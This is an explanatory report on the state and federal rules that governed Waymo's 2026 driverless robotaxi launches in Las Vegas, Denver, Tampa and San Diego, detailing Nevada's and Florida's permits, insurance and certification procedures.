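# State rules in Nevada, Colorado and Florida behind Waymo's 2026 driverless expansion

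## What Waymo announced in July 2026 and which permissions a robotaxi needs

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that passengers order through a phone app and that travels with nobody in the driver's seat. The leading operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Quartz reported that Waymo had roughly 4,000 vehicles in U.S. service in May 2026 and was aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year.

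No single license lets a company run a robotaxi service across the United States. Each state makes its own rules for driverless cars, and in some states one agency decides whether the car may drive and another whether the company may charge for the ride. In the summer of 2026 Waymo dealt with these rules in four cities at about the same time: Las Vegas in Nevada, Denver in Colorado, Tampa in Florida and San Diego in California. How much government approval it needed, and from whom, differed considerably among the four.

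### The announcement of 8 July

In a blog post on 8 July 2026, Waymo (2026) wrote that it would "soon begin driving fully autonomously, without a human specialist behind the wheel" in all four cities. The specialist, whom most people outside the company call a "safety driver", is an employee who sits in the driver's seat during testing, ready to take over. Waymo uses "fully autonomous" and "rider-only" for driving on public roads with no human behind the wheel; a plainer term is driverless operation. Waymo's employees were to be the first passengers. The company gave no date for public rides, but expected to welcome the public "soon" and suggested downloading the app in the meantime.

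Several outlets reported instead that Waymo had already started driverless service in Las Vegas. NBC Palm Springs, in *Waymo Expanding Robotaxi Service to Four More U.S. Cities* (2026), a story from CNN's wire service, reported that Waymo's driverless cars were "now on the streets of Las Vegas" and that the other three cities would follow. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, wrote for the trade site EVwire that Waymo had activated driverless rides there that day. In September, Electrek still reported, in *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*, that Waymo had "flipped Las Vegas to fully driverless" in July.

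Waymo's blog post does not support this. It uses "soon" for Las Vegas and the other three cities in the same sentence, and its opening lines say the company is preparing to launch in all four. Quartz reported it that way. Alvarez cited a Waymo message on X and a CNBC report, so a few cars may already have been driving in Las Vegas on 8 July with no one at the wheel. Even if so, the service had not opened to the public, and Waymo was not allowed to sell rides. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026), the state agency that licenses passenger transport, had published a notice of Waymo's application in June and was accepting protests against it until 16 July.

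Waymo also continued testing with a human aboard in Las Vegas after July. *Waymo, Vay, and Zoox in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) includes footage from 5 September of a Waymo with a safety driver. One car is little evidence about the rest of the fleet, since a company can run some cars with a safety driver and others without.

Waymo opened public rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* announced the launch, and the date comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026), which reported that day that it was happening "today". Electrek put the launch on a Monday, but 1 September was a Tuesday. Las Vegas followed on 14 September with a few dozen vehicles, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters report.

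Waymo said it would admit riders gradually from a waiting list that tens of thousands of people in each city had joined, although Electrek wrote that anyone in the three cities could now hail a ride. Admitting people from a list can last for months. In Dallas, Waymo took its first riders from such a list in February 2026 and let in everyone else on 4 August. The September dates therefore mark when the first members of the public rode, and a Denver resident who downloaded the app on the morning service began there may well have had to wait.

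### Driving, charging and serving the airport

A robotaxi company may need up to three separate approvals: to drive without a human driver, to carry paying passengers and to serve an airport. News reports often describe these as a single "approval", but a company may hold one for a long time without the others.

**Permission to drive** is the legal right to run a car on public roads with no human driver. State laws on this mostly concern the automated driving system, the hardware and software that together do all the driving. Cruise control that keeps a car in its lane while a human watches the road does not qualify, because the human is still responsible for part of the driving. Waymo calls its system, now in its sixth generation, the "Waymo Driver". It includes the sensors, computers and programs but not the car. Waymo runs the sixth-generation system in the Ojai, a van-like vehicle built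 by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and in July began testing it in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with a specialist aboard.

Every such system is limited to an operational design domain, the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is designed to work. A company might design a system for city streets in dry weather, but not for freeways or snow. The domain can also be a legal limit. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain in which a company may drive without a human. Waymo noted in a filing with the state's other robotaxi regulator that the DMV had approved the Zeekr vehicle for its driverless domains. Adding a vehicle or city in California can therefore require going back to the DMV.

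If the system fails when there is no one in the front seat to take over, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is a safe state, usually a stop. If a sensor failed on a street in Tampa, for example, the car would slow down, pull over to the curb if it could, and stop with its hazard lights on. Stopping is usually safe for the passengers, but it can inconvenience or endanger other people if the car blocks a traffic lane or stops in front of a fire station.

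A state can rely on self-certification to establish that a car can do all this. The company signs a statement that its vehicles meet the legal requirements, and the state accepts it without a government test. Nevada is the clearest example among the four states. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a February presentation by the Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), states that the agency does not test or certify vehicles before companies test them on the road. A company that wants to test submits documents covering, among other things, a bond, insurance and fees. DMV staff review the documents, and if they meet the requirements, the agency issues a certificate of compliance and a set of red license plates. The review covers only paperwork, so it would catch a missing insurance policy but not a car that misjudges a left turn.

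**Permission to carry paying passengers** is the legal right to sell rides. It comes from older laws written for taxis, limousines and buses, and often from a different agency, which deals with matters such as fares, insurance and vehicle inspections. In Las Vegas, Waymo had to get the two permissions separately. Before the launch, the local site Secret Las Vegas listed them as a certificate of compliance from the Nevada DMV and approval from the Nevada Transportation Authority to charge for rides. Waymo got the Transportation Authority's approval in August.

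Nevada treats carrying passengers and charging them as separate permissions. Zoox, an Amazon-owned competitor of Waymo, opened a free driverless service to the public on the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025. Asian Journal's *Zoox launches free, fully driverless robotaxi rides on the Las Vegas Strip* reported that Nevada regulators had authorized the trips but had not yet cleared the company to charge. Zoox began charging in August 2026, according to Reuters, after carrying passengers for most of a year without being allowed to charge them. The same distinction makes it practical for Waymo to start in Nevada as it usually does, with free rides for employees, while an application to charge is still pending. California draws the line elsewhere and regulates some passenger service even when it is free.

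**Permission to serve an airport** comes from the airport's operator, which controls its roads, curbs and pickup areas. Nevada's approval to charge for rides in Las Vegas did not include the airport. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry noted in *Nevada Transportation Authority approves autonomous vehicle network applications* that airport service requires separate authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation. When Waymo (2025) first announced its Las Vegas plans in November 2025, it promised to serve the Strip but said only that it was "working to eventually serve the airport".

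Waymo has also opened to the public in other cities before serving their airports. It was still testing at Nashville's airport when it opened to everyone in that city in June 2026, and at Love Field's terminals when it did the same in Dallas in August. Visitors who fly into a city with public Waymo service may therefore not be able to get a robotaxi at the airport. Waymo did not explain how much of the delay in either city was due to getting the airport's consent and how much to its own testing.

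### What Washington regulates and what it leaves to the states

All three permissions come from states or local bodies. States license drivers, write traffic law, register vehicles, require insurance and regulate passenger transport. The federal government regulates the vehicle itself through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for the design and equipment of cars and oversees recalls when a model has a safety defect. Federal law also relies on self-certification. The manufacturer certifies that an ordinary new model meets the standards, and NHTSA does not approve the model before it goes on sale but can act later if it does not comply.

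This arrangement works well for an ordinary car, where the vehicle and the driver are separate. NHTSA is responsible for dealing with badly designed brakes, and the state for dealing with a driver who runs a red light. An automated driving system blurs the division because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. A robotaxi that runs a red light violates traffic law and may also have a design defect. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall, which may require only an update if the fault is in software. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but it does not issue a national permit to drive without a human.

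Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel, and the federal standards were written for cars that have one, so the company needed federal approval for the vehicle as well as Nevada's permission to charge fares. The federal requirement was therefore part of the reason Zoox's rides on the Strip stayed free for so long. The Nevada Independent reported in the summer of 2026 that Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, called the federal approval an important milestone. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so it did not face this obstacle in any of the four cities, and its approvals were mostly a matter of state law.

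The federal role may soon grow. In mid-July 2026, a week after Waymo's announcement, the Trump administration was working on new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). States have traditionally policed driving behavior through traffic law, so a federal standard for it would be a bigger change than another rule about equipment such as headlights or seat belts.

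### Bills in Congress

Congress could redraw the division through preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from regulating something. States do this to cities, for example when a legislature forbids local councils to license robotaxis. The main federal example is the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which would set national safety standards, preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and other manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo has pushed for the bill, and unions have resisted it.

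It is unclear how much state law the bill would preempt. Torque News, in an opinion piece supporting the bill, described it as giving NHTSA authority over the design, construction and performance of these vehicles while leaving traffic law, registration and insurance to the states. Under that division, states could probably keep licensing passenger carriers. Approving the conditions in which a system may drive, as the California DMV does, looks much closer to regulating performance, so states would be more likely to lose that power. In January, Sidley Austin's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also described a federal data repository that would replace NHTSA's present crash-reporting order. State and local transportation agencies could view the data but could no longer demand crash reports that the repository already covered.

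The bill's prospects were poor to middling when Waymo made its announcement. Congress had failed to pass two earlier versions, from 2017 and 2021. A House Energy and Commerce panel advanced this one by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February 2026. Representative Debbie Dingell of Michigan withdrew as a co-sponsor and voted against the draft, though she expected an eventual bipartisan deal, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. In mid-June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the full committee would agree on anything. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review published that month by the law firm Covington, called the path to a comprehensive federal framework uncertain.

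The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion transportation package, had much wider support, and left the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee in May by 62 votes to 2. It would create the first federal framework for autonomous commercial motor vehicles in interstate commerce, mainly trucks, and might override some state and local rules on them, according to Sidley Austin's *The BUILD America 250 Act*. Its relevance to Waymo is indirect. Sidley Austin had suggested in January that Congress might include some form of the SELF DRIVE Act in the larger package, which was meant to replace a transportation law due to expire on 30 September 2026. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California proposed a narrower bill seeking national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from getting in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal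 bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

None of this replaced state authority before Waymo's launches. Nevada and California were still granting their own permissions in August, weeks before the first public rides. The table gives the dates for each city and the main agencies Waymo had to deal with.

| City | Waymo's announcement | First public rides | Agencies involved |
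|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 8 July 2026 | 14 September 2026 | Nevada DMV (driving); Nevada Transportation Authority (paid rides); Clark County Department of Aviation (airport) |
| Denver | 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Colorado Public Utilities Commission (paid rides) |
| Tampa | 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles (vehicle registration) |
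| San Diego | 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | California DMV (driving); California Public Utilities Commission (passenger service) |

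## Nevada's law on driverless cars and Waymo's position in July 2026

Nevada passed its first law on driverless cars, Assembly Bill 511, in 2011. It created chapter 482A of the Nevada Revised Statutes, the state's collected laws. *Chapter 482A* (2011) originally had seven sections. Five were definitions, one covered the regulations that the Nevada DMV had to write, and one covered a special endorsement on the driver's license.

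Nevada wrote its early rules on the assumption that someone would be in charge of the car. The Nevada DMV's *LCB File No. R084-11* (2012), which took effect on 1 March 2012, required Nevada license holders to have an endorsement to use a car's autonomous mode and required the operator to obey traffic law. The regulation also provided for private, DMV-licensed certification facilities. In 2013 Senate Bill 313 added a $5 million insurance requirement for testing and a rule that a human operator must sit where he or she can take control immediately.

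In 2017, Assembly Bill 69 removed Nevada's requirement for a human operator in fully autonomous vehicles. Waymo supported the bill through the Self-Driving Coalition, an industry group that also included Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Industry embraces Nevada autonomous vehicle law*. General Motors also testified for it, and Governor Brian Sandoval signed it on 16 June. Section 482A.200, which created the license endorsement in 2011, has since 2017 barred any interpretation of Nevada traffic law that would require a human driver in a fully autonomous vehicle while its system is driving. If a law requires a physical act from the driver, the system is treated as performing it.

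The 2017 act also created chapter 706B, which covers companies that carry passengers in driverless vehicles. Nevada's distinction between permission to drive and permission to carry paying passengers therefore dates from that act.

### What the 2025 session changed

The legislature has not amended chapter 482A since 2017. Each section of the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 482A* (2026), revised that April, ends with a note listing the laws that created or changed it, and the latest date in these notes is 2017.

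Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road* counted Nevada among the states that enacted legislation on driverless vehicles in 2025, based on a database of the National Conference of State Legislatures, but did not name the Nevada law. This was most likely Assembly Bill 523, which the Nevada Legislature's *Statutes of the State of Nevada* (2025) lists as approved on 19 May. The bill revised the minimum insurance for ride-hailing companies, their drivers and providers of a "monitored autonomous vehicle". Those providers come under chapter 706A, the state's ride-hailing law, so the bill did not affect the permission to drive without a human. Chapter 706B was amended once in 2025, in a clause about carriers that contract with the Nevada Health Authority.

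Two bills that would have had a greater effect failed. Senate Bill 395 (2025), from Senator Ohrenschall, would have changed the rules on when a human operator must be present. The Nevada Independent described it as requiring a person aboard heavy vehicles at all times, so it would probably have affected trucks but not robotaxis. It passed the Senate on 16 April and lapsed in the Assembly on 24 May, according to Plural Policy's *SB 395* (2025). Senate Bill 382 would have authorized marker lamps that tell other road users when an automated driving system is in control. LegiPlex's *Nevada 2025 Regular Session All Bills* (2025) lists it as having failed in early June.

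### What a driverless car must be able to do

Chapter 482A takes its categories from J3016, which defines the engineering association SAE International's levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself but a human must be ready to take over. At level 4, no human needs to be ready to take over within the car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in. At level 5, it can drive itself anywhere. Nevada calls all three levels "autonomous" and reserves "fully autonomous vehicle" for levels 4 and 5. Waymo's cars, which work only within a set area, are at level 4.

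Section 482A.070 still generally requires a human operator to sit in the car, able to take control immediately. A fully autonomous vehicle may drive with no one aboard if it can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure that leaves its system unable to drive. The chapter requires only a "reasonably safe state" and sets no minimum number of test miles, no maximum crash rate and no road exam.

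Section 482A.080 requires an autonomous vehicle to be capable of obeying traffic law, but the sentence covers only vehicles driven "with a human operator". The exception for empty cars refers only to the paragraph on the minimal risk condition. Read literally, the requirement therefore does not apply when there is no human to correct a mistake. The legislature almost certainly did not intend this gap, and it makes little practical difference because the traffic laws themselves still apply to the car.

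To be registered, the car also needs the label that federal rules require a manufacturer to attach. Under another section, a carmaker is not liable for a defect that someone else caused by converting its car into an autonomous one. This could protect companies such as Zeekr and Hyundai, whose vehicles carry Waymo's system, though a court might have to decide whether a car built in cooperation with Waymo has been "converted by a third party".

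The chapter also allows only the Nevada DMV to regulate the technology of these vehicles, and any rule on it from a city, a county or another state agency is void. Local governments may not tax the cars or charge fees for them. Las Vegas therefore could not have refused Waymo's driverless cars or made it apply for a city permit to test them. The DMV's regulations may not impose requirements beyond those in the chapter, and they take effect at least 180 days after adoption.

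### Testing and operations

The Nevada DMV has one procedure for testing and another for what it calls "operations", meaning ordinary use after testing. Both end in a certificate of compliance. The table is based on the agency's February 2026 presentation.

| | Testing | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| What the company files | Testing registry application | Certification registry packet |
| Special financial cover | $5 million, as insurance, a bond or a cash deposit | None |
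| Fees | $100 for the business certificate; $20.50 per vehicle for new plates, $12 to renew | None |
| What the certificate covers | Testing, with red plates for each vehicle | A make, model and year, which the company can then register |

In the operations packet, the manufacturer or developer certifies that it complies with chapter 482A. For a driverless car, the central claim is that it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles also expects the vehicle to meet all federal safety standards. Because the certificate covers only the make, model and year in the packet, a company that puts the same system into a different model must file again. For instance, a certificate for Waymo's Ojai would not cover the Hyundai Ioniq 5, but Waymo could add more Ojais of the same model year without certifying again.

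Nevada requires more financial protection from a company testing a few cars than from one running a large fleet. The $5 million requirement applies only to testing. Once a company moves on to operations, the DMV requires only the same minimum insurance as for an ordinary motorist: $25,000 for injury to one person, $50,000 for all injuries in a crash and $20,000 for property damage. Paid robotaxi trips have a separate, higher insurance minimum under chapter 706B. A company in operations also does not have to report crashes to the DMV. A fleet in regular service covers far more miles than a few test cars, though the legislature may have considered testing the more dangerous stage.

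In Nevada, a company can remove the human from a car before testing is finished. Section 482A.070 allows a fully autonomous vehicle to be "tested or operated" with nobody inside, so a car on red testing plates can legally drive empty. The chapter does not define where testing ends. *License*, the section of the Nevada Administrative Code on testing certificates, provides only that the plates authorize "solely the testing" of the vehicle. Trips by employees who report problems to the engineers easily fit that description, but a commercial service for the public would be much harder to describe as a test.

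The Nevada DMV's web page *Register a Vehicle* confirms that the department does not test vehicles for operations either. The statute allows a private facility licensed by the DMV to certify vehicles, an option left over from 2012, but the manufacturer or developer can do so instead. If a company's statement turns out to be false, the state can impose penalties.

Self-certification can go wrong even when a company hides nothing. Zoox certified that its robotaxi met federal safety standards, although it has no steering wheel or mirrors, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The agency closed the investigation in August 2025 by granting the vehicle an exemption, and Zoox had to remove or cover its statements of compliance, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox's Las Vegas robotaxi service moved closer to reality with federal exemption*. Zoox had been running purpose-built robotaxis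 in Las Vegas since June 2023. Federal investigators can dispute a manufacturer's claim of compliance, but the Nevada DMV's procedure has no equivalent step for checking, before a car goes on the road, whether it stops safely when its system fails.

Nevada officials have begun to re-examine the arrangement. A working group of the state's advisory committee on traffic safety met for the first time in January 2026 to examine the program's safety and to make the process clearer for the agencies involved, the companies and the public.

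### Tesla's two certificates

Tesla's path through the two procedures is better documented than Waymo's. It applied for a testing certificate on 3 September 2025. Hailey Foster, a DMV spokeswoman, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the department processed the application on 12 September and sent the certificate and plates the same day (*Tesla gets green light to test autopilot in Nevada*). That took seven working days, at the fast end of the seven to ten given on the DMV's application form. Foster added that Tesla had nothing in operation yet, "no robotaxis or anything of the sort".

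The trade site EVMagz reported that Tesla later filed its operations packet and received the second certificate. The DMV had reviewed only Tesla's own statement, so EVMagz overstated the result when it said this confirmed that Tesla's system "meets state safety and operational standards". The site correctly reported that Tesla could now run its cars on public roads but still needed a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority to charge for rides.

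Tesla applied for that permit separately. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) for Tesla Robotaxi, published in June, covered up to 5,000 vehicles in the first year. The DMV had not capped the number of cars, and its certificate did not help Tesla get permission to charge fares. The Authority approved Tesla's and Waymo's applications at the same August meeting.

### What Waymo filed with the Nevada DMV

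There is no public record of what Waymo filed with the Nevada DMV or when. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Chapter 482A* includes a section on the confidentiality of documents that companies submit, which allows disclosure in certain circumstances. Waymo's application to the Nevada Transportation Authority is only partly public. Waymo asked the Authority to keep some of the information confidential, and the Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026) directs readers to a redacted copy at its Las Vegas office.

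Waymo was already testing on the Strip with specialists aboard, which required a testing certificate and the $5 million in cover. Before connecting paying passengers to its cars, it had to comply with chapter 482A, so it should have completed the operations procedure by 14 September, when public service began. It may have finished long before July or only in August.

The missing date matters less for the July announcement than it might seem. Waymo could have carried employees in driverless cars under the testing certificate, provided the trips were tests, or under an operations certificate if it had one. In both cases, the DMV gave permission and Waymo itself vouched for the cars.

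### Did unpaid employee rides need a second permit?

On 8 July Waymo had no permit under chapter 706B, and the period for protests against its application had eight days left. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Chapter 706B* (2026) requires a permit from any "autonomous vehicle network company" that does business in the state, and defines such a company as an entity that connects passengers to fully autonomous vehicles "for compensation". On its plain wording, this definition does not cover free rides for employees, so Waymo did not yet need the permit to carry them and the DMV's permission was enough.

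Other parts of the chapter make this less certain. A company must disclose its rates "if a fare is charged", and its receipts must itemize "the fare, if any". The legislature evidently expected some companies with permits to give free rides. This suggests that a free ride is not automatically outside the chapter, though it does not establish that a free service needs a permit, because a company that normally charges might also offer a free first trip. The chapter also does not define "compensation". If a hotel paid a robotaxi company to bring guests, the company would arguably be working for compensation even though the guests rode free.

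Zoox had a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority for its free public service, so that service is not proof that free rides are exempt from needing one. The Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), dated 18 June, gave Zoox interim permission to carry passengers in Clark County "as free rides only", with no more than 65 vehicles. That August, Authority spokeswoman Teri Williams confirmed to the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox had been giving free rides under this interim permission.

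The order complicates the simple argument from "compensation". It authorizes Zoox to operate "as an autonomous vehicle network company" but forbids it to charge, although compensation is part of the definition of such a company. The Authority may read the term broadly, perhaps to include payments from partners or the commercial value of a free launch. It may also have treated the interim permit as the first stage of Zoox's pending application for paid service. The Authority did not specify which in its order. In either case, Zoox's free public rides are not evidence that the DMV's permission is enough for a free public service.

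Zoox's earlier employee rides are a closer parallel to Waymo's plan. Zoox opened its Las Vegas robotaxis first to employees, then to their friends and family, and finally to the public, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. The purpose-built vehicles arrived in June 2023. The docket number in the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025), 24-12019, suggests that Zoox applied in December 2024, about a year and a half later. Employees were probably riding in the vehicles before then. Zoox's permit number, AVNC 001, also suggests that the Authority had not issued this type of permit before.

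The inference is therefore reasonably sound for employees, who paid nothing and were not members of the public, and whose trips could count as testing under chapter 482A. The Authority has published no ruling on the point, however, and some of the wording could support a stricter view. Friends and family are harder to classify, since they are neither staff nor customers. For free rides offered to anyone with the app, the safer reading is that Waymo would have needed the Authority's permission, as Zoox had. Waymo admitted its first public riders in Las Vegas only after the Authority's approval in August, so it did not have to test that reading.

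## Florida's law on driverless cars and Waymo's start in Tampa

Florida requires neither of the two approvals that Waymo needed in Las Vegas. No state agency certifies a driverless car before it goes on the road or licenses a robotaxi company to charge for rides. Waymo could therefore go from carrying employees in Tampa to carrying paying customers without applying to the state again. The law is mostly in three sections of the Florida Statutes: 316.85 on driving, 319.145 on the vehicle and 627.749 on insurance.

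### How Florida removed the driver, 2012 to 2019

Florida passed its first law on self-driving cars in 2012, a year after Nevada. CS/HB 1207 passed the House on 2 March and the Senate a week later, and the governor approved it on 13 April, according to the final staff analysis on the Florida Senate's website (2012). The act defined the technology, authorized its use and asked the Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles for a report. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/HB 1207* (2012) also includes a finding that the state "does not prohibit or specifically regulate" autonomous technology on public roads. Legislators evidently believed these cars were already legal and wrote the act to encourage them under a few conditions.

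Those conditions resembled Nevada's at the time. Anyone with a valid driver's license could operate a self-driving car, but a company had to prove it had $5 million in insurance before testing one, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Florida Law Creates Opportunity for AVs in the Sunshine State* (2018). The testing section, reproduced in Justia's *Operation of vehicles equipped with autonomous technology on roads for testing purposes* (2012), required a human operator to be present. The car also needed a control within the operator's easy reach to switch the system off.

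The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 7027* (2016) removed most of these conditions. It deleted the requirement for a human operator during tests and the financial requirements for testing companies. It also deleted the separate rules on who could test, so testing and ordinary driving came under the same provision. Nevada, by contrast, still requires $5 million in cover for testing.

The 2016 law still relied on a licensed person, though not necessarily one in the car. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2016) defined the operator as whoever engaged the system, aboard or not. If the technology failed, the car had to alert the operator, and it had to be able to stop completely if the operator did not take over. When the next act passed, the Tampa Bay Times (2019) reported that existing law allowed self-driving cars if a person was inside as backup, which is hard to reconcile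 with the 2016 wording.

HB 311, the 2019 act, removed the requirement for a licensed operator. Governor Ron DeSantis signed it on 13 June at a test track in Auburndale, and it took effect on 1 July. The act made the automated driving system the legal operator, applied the state's ride-hailing law to robotaxi companies and barred local governments from adding their own rules. It also allowed "teleoperation", in which a person drives the car remotely. According to a Florida Senate summary, a remote operator must be physically in the United States and hold a U.S. driver's license.

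| | After the 2012 act | After the 2016 act | After the 2019 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal operator | Licensed person who engages the system | Licensed person who engages the system | The automated driving system |
| Human aboard during tests | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Special insurance for testing | $5 million | None | None |
| Special insurance for robotaxi networks | None | None | $1 million in liability cover, plus other cover |

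### The 2025 and 2026 sessions

The Legislature has not amended section 316.85 since 2019. The history note in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) ends with the 2019 act, and Syfert's *Florida Statute 316.85* (2025), a law firm's reprint of the 2025 edition, has the same provisions on driving without a human. SB 462, the main transportation package of 2025, amended none of the three sections on driverless cars, judging by the list in LobbyTools' *Bill Summary* (2025). The bill did amend section 316.003, which defines terms for the whole traffic code, including those for autonomous vehicles.

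The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026), from Representative Nixon, would have stopped Waymo's plan for Tampa by barring autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers for hire unless a licensed human was aboard and able to take control. It would have taken effect on 1 July, a week before Waymo's announcement. The bill went to a House subcommittee in January and died there on 13 March without a recorded vote, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1469* (2026). A related bill, the Florida Senate's *SB 1258* (2026), would have required a licensed human in vehicles delivering commercial goods to homes and businesses, and it failed the same day.

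A broader transportation bill, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220* (2026), came much closer to passing. The Senate passed it by 35 votes to 1, and the House passed a different version by 87 to 23. The Senate rejected the House's version, and the bill died when the session ended. Its failure made little difference to robotaxi companies' obligations. The summary in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) mentions autonomous vehicles only in two provisions, which would have made it a felony to shoot into one or deliberately cause it more than $200 of damage.

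### What the law requires of the car

Section 316.85 allows a fully autonomous vehicle to drive on Florida's roads without an application for permission, with or without a human operator aboard. No licensed human has to operate the vehicle, and the automated driving system counts as the operator under the traffic code while it is engaged. The section also forbids interpreting Florida's other traffic and motor vehicle laws as requiring a licensed driver unless a law specifically provides for one.

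The Legislature made a matching change to the rules on driver's licenses. Under the Florida Senate's *Exemption* (2025), the licensing chapter does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle that is driving itself without a human operator. Therefore, no one in the car or in a control room needs a license for a driverless Waymo trip in Tampa. The 2019 act also adjusted some of drivers' duties after a crash, and it left open to dispute who is responsible for a traffic ticket.

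Section 319.145 sets the technical requirements for autonomous vehicles registered in Florida. When federal law requires it, the manufacturer must certify the vehicle under the federal safety standards and attach a certification label that mentions any exemption. A vehicle with no steering wheel, like Zoox's, could therefore qualify in Florida once it had a federal exemption.

The car must also be capable of obeying state traffic law whether or not its automated driving system is engaged. Florida's wording avoids a gap in Nevada's chapter 482A, where the equivalent sentence covers only vehicles driven with a human operator. Florida's requirement is still modest, because a car that usually stops for red lights is capable of doing so, and the section sets no maximum error rate.

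Florida requires a fully autonomous vehicle to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if a failure leaves its system unable to do all the driving within its operational design domain. Like Nevada, Florida describes this condition as a "reasonably safe state," such as a complete stop with the hazard lights on. This section of the law does not require the car to leave the traffic lane first, so a Waymo stopped in the middle of the street could still meet the definition.

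If a federal safety regulation conflicts with section 319.145, the federal regulation prevails. The new federal rules that the Trump administration was preparing in July could therefore change what Florida requires of the car without any action by the Legislature.

### No permit or safety review before launch

None of these laws gives a state agency the job of approving a launch. Section 316.85 does not mention a permit, a test drive or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a company might submit to show that its cars are safe). Section 319.145 does not require anyone to approve the operational design domain, which the company chooses and which matters only for deciding whether a car can cope with a failure. The ride-hailing law, which also applies to robotaxi companies, does not require a state permit either.

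In late 2016, PolitiFact confirmed state Senator Jeff Brandes's statement that Florida required no permit for driverless cars. California had just revoked the registration of 16 Uber cars because the company lacked a testing permit. Brandes later introduced the Senate version of Florida's 2019 act, which removed requirements for a human operator and did not create a permit.

A robotaxi needs the same title and registration as any other car. Until July 2024, companies mailed the documents for an autonomous vehicle to the headquarters of the state motor vehicle agency. That month, the Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles (2024) announced in an information notice, *Autonomous Vehicles*, that county tax collectors' offices and license plate agencies, where Floridians register their own cars, would handle them instead. Clerks there can check the paperwork but can't assess how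 the car drives, so the state is unlikely to have moved the work to these offices if it meant registration to serve as a safety review.

Florida checks less in advance than Nevada does, although neither state tests the cars itself. Florida has no equivalent of Nevada's certificate of compliance. It also has no separate testing stage, so Waymo did not have to show that its employees' rides counted as tests.

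### Robotaxi networks and their insurance

Florida law calls a robotaxi service an "on-demand autonomous vehicle network". Section 316.003 defines this as a passenger service that uses an app or other digital means to connect people to fully autonomous vehicles, either exclusively or alongside ordinary cars. The definition covers both free and paid rides. Neither kind of service needs a permit in Florida, whereas in Nevada it is unclear whether free rides require one.

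These networks must follow section 627.748, the law for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, except for provisions that reasonably apply only to a human driver. For example, Waymo has no drivers to run criminal background checks on, but it must still follow the rules on telling passengers the fare.

The insurance requirement is more specific. It applies while a fully autonomous vehicle is driving itself and is logged on to a network or carrying out a ride that a passenger has booked. FindLaw's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025) gives the minimum cover:

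- at least $1 million in primary liability cover for death, bodily injury and property damage
- personal injury protection, the "no-fault" cover that pays for some of an injured person's costs whoever caused the crash, at the minimum amounts for Florida motorists
- cover for crashes with drivers who have too little insurance or none, as another section of the insurance code requires

The vehicle's owner or the network may hold the insurance policy, or they may split the coverage. This flexibility matters little to a company that owns its cars and runs the app, but it would help a network that used other people's cars.

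The $1 million insurance requirement applies only when a car is logged on to a network, so this section does not cover a car that a company is testing without logging it on. The requirement probably applied when Waymo employees ordered rides through its app, because the law does not exempt networks that carry only employees. If so, the insurance minimum would not have changed when Waymo moved from employee to public rides.

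### What cities and airports may require

Subsection (6) of section 316.85 bars local governments from imposing "any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement, or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles, their driving systems or the people who operate them. The ban expressly covers passenger service. Tampa could not have made Waymo buy the equivalent of a taxi license, pay the city for each ride, limit the size of its fleet or stay within a service area set by the city.

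The Legislature's stated reason was "uniformity of laws" across the state. This helps companies considerably, since a trip across the Tampa Bay area can pass through several cities and more than one county. Waymo was already running in Orlando before it launched in Tampa, and it did not need to negotiate a second set of local rules.

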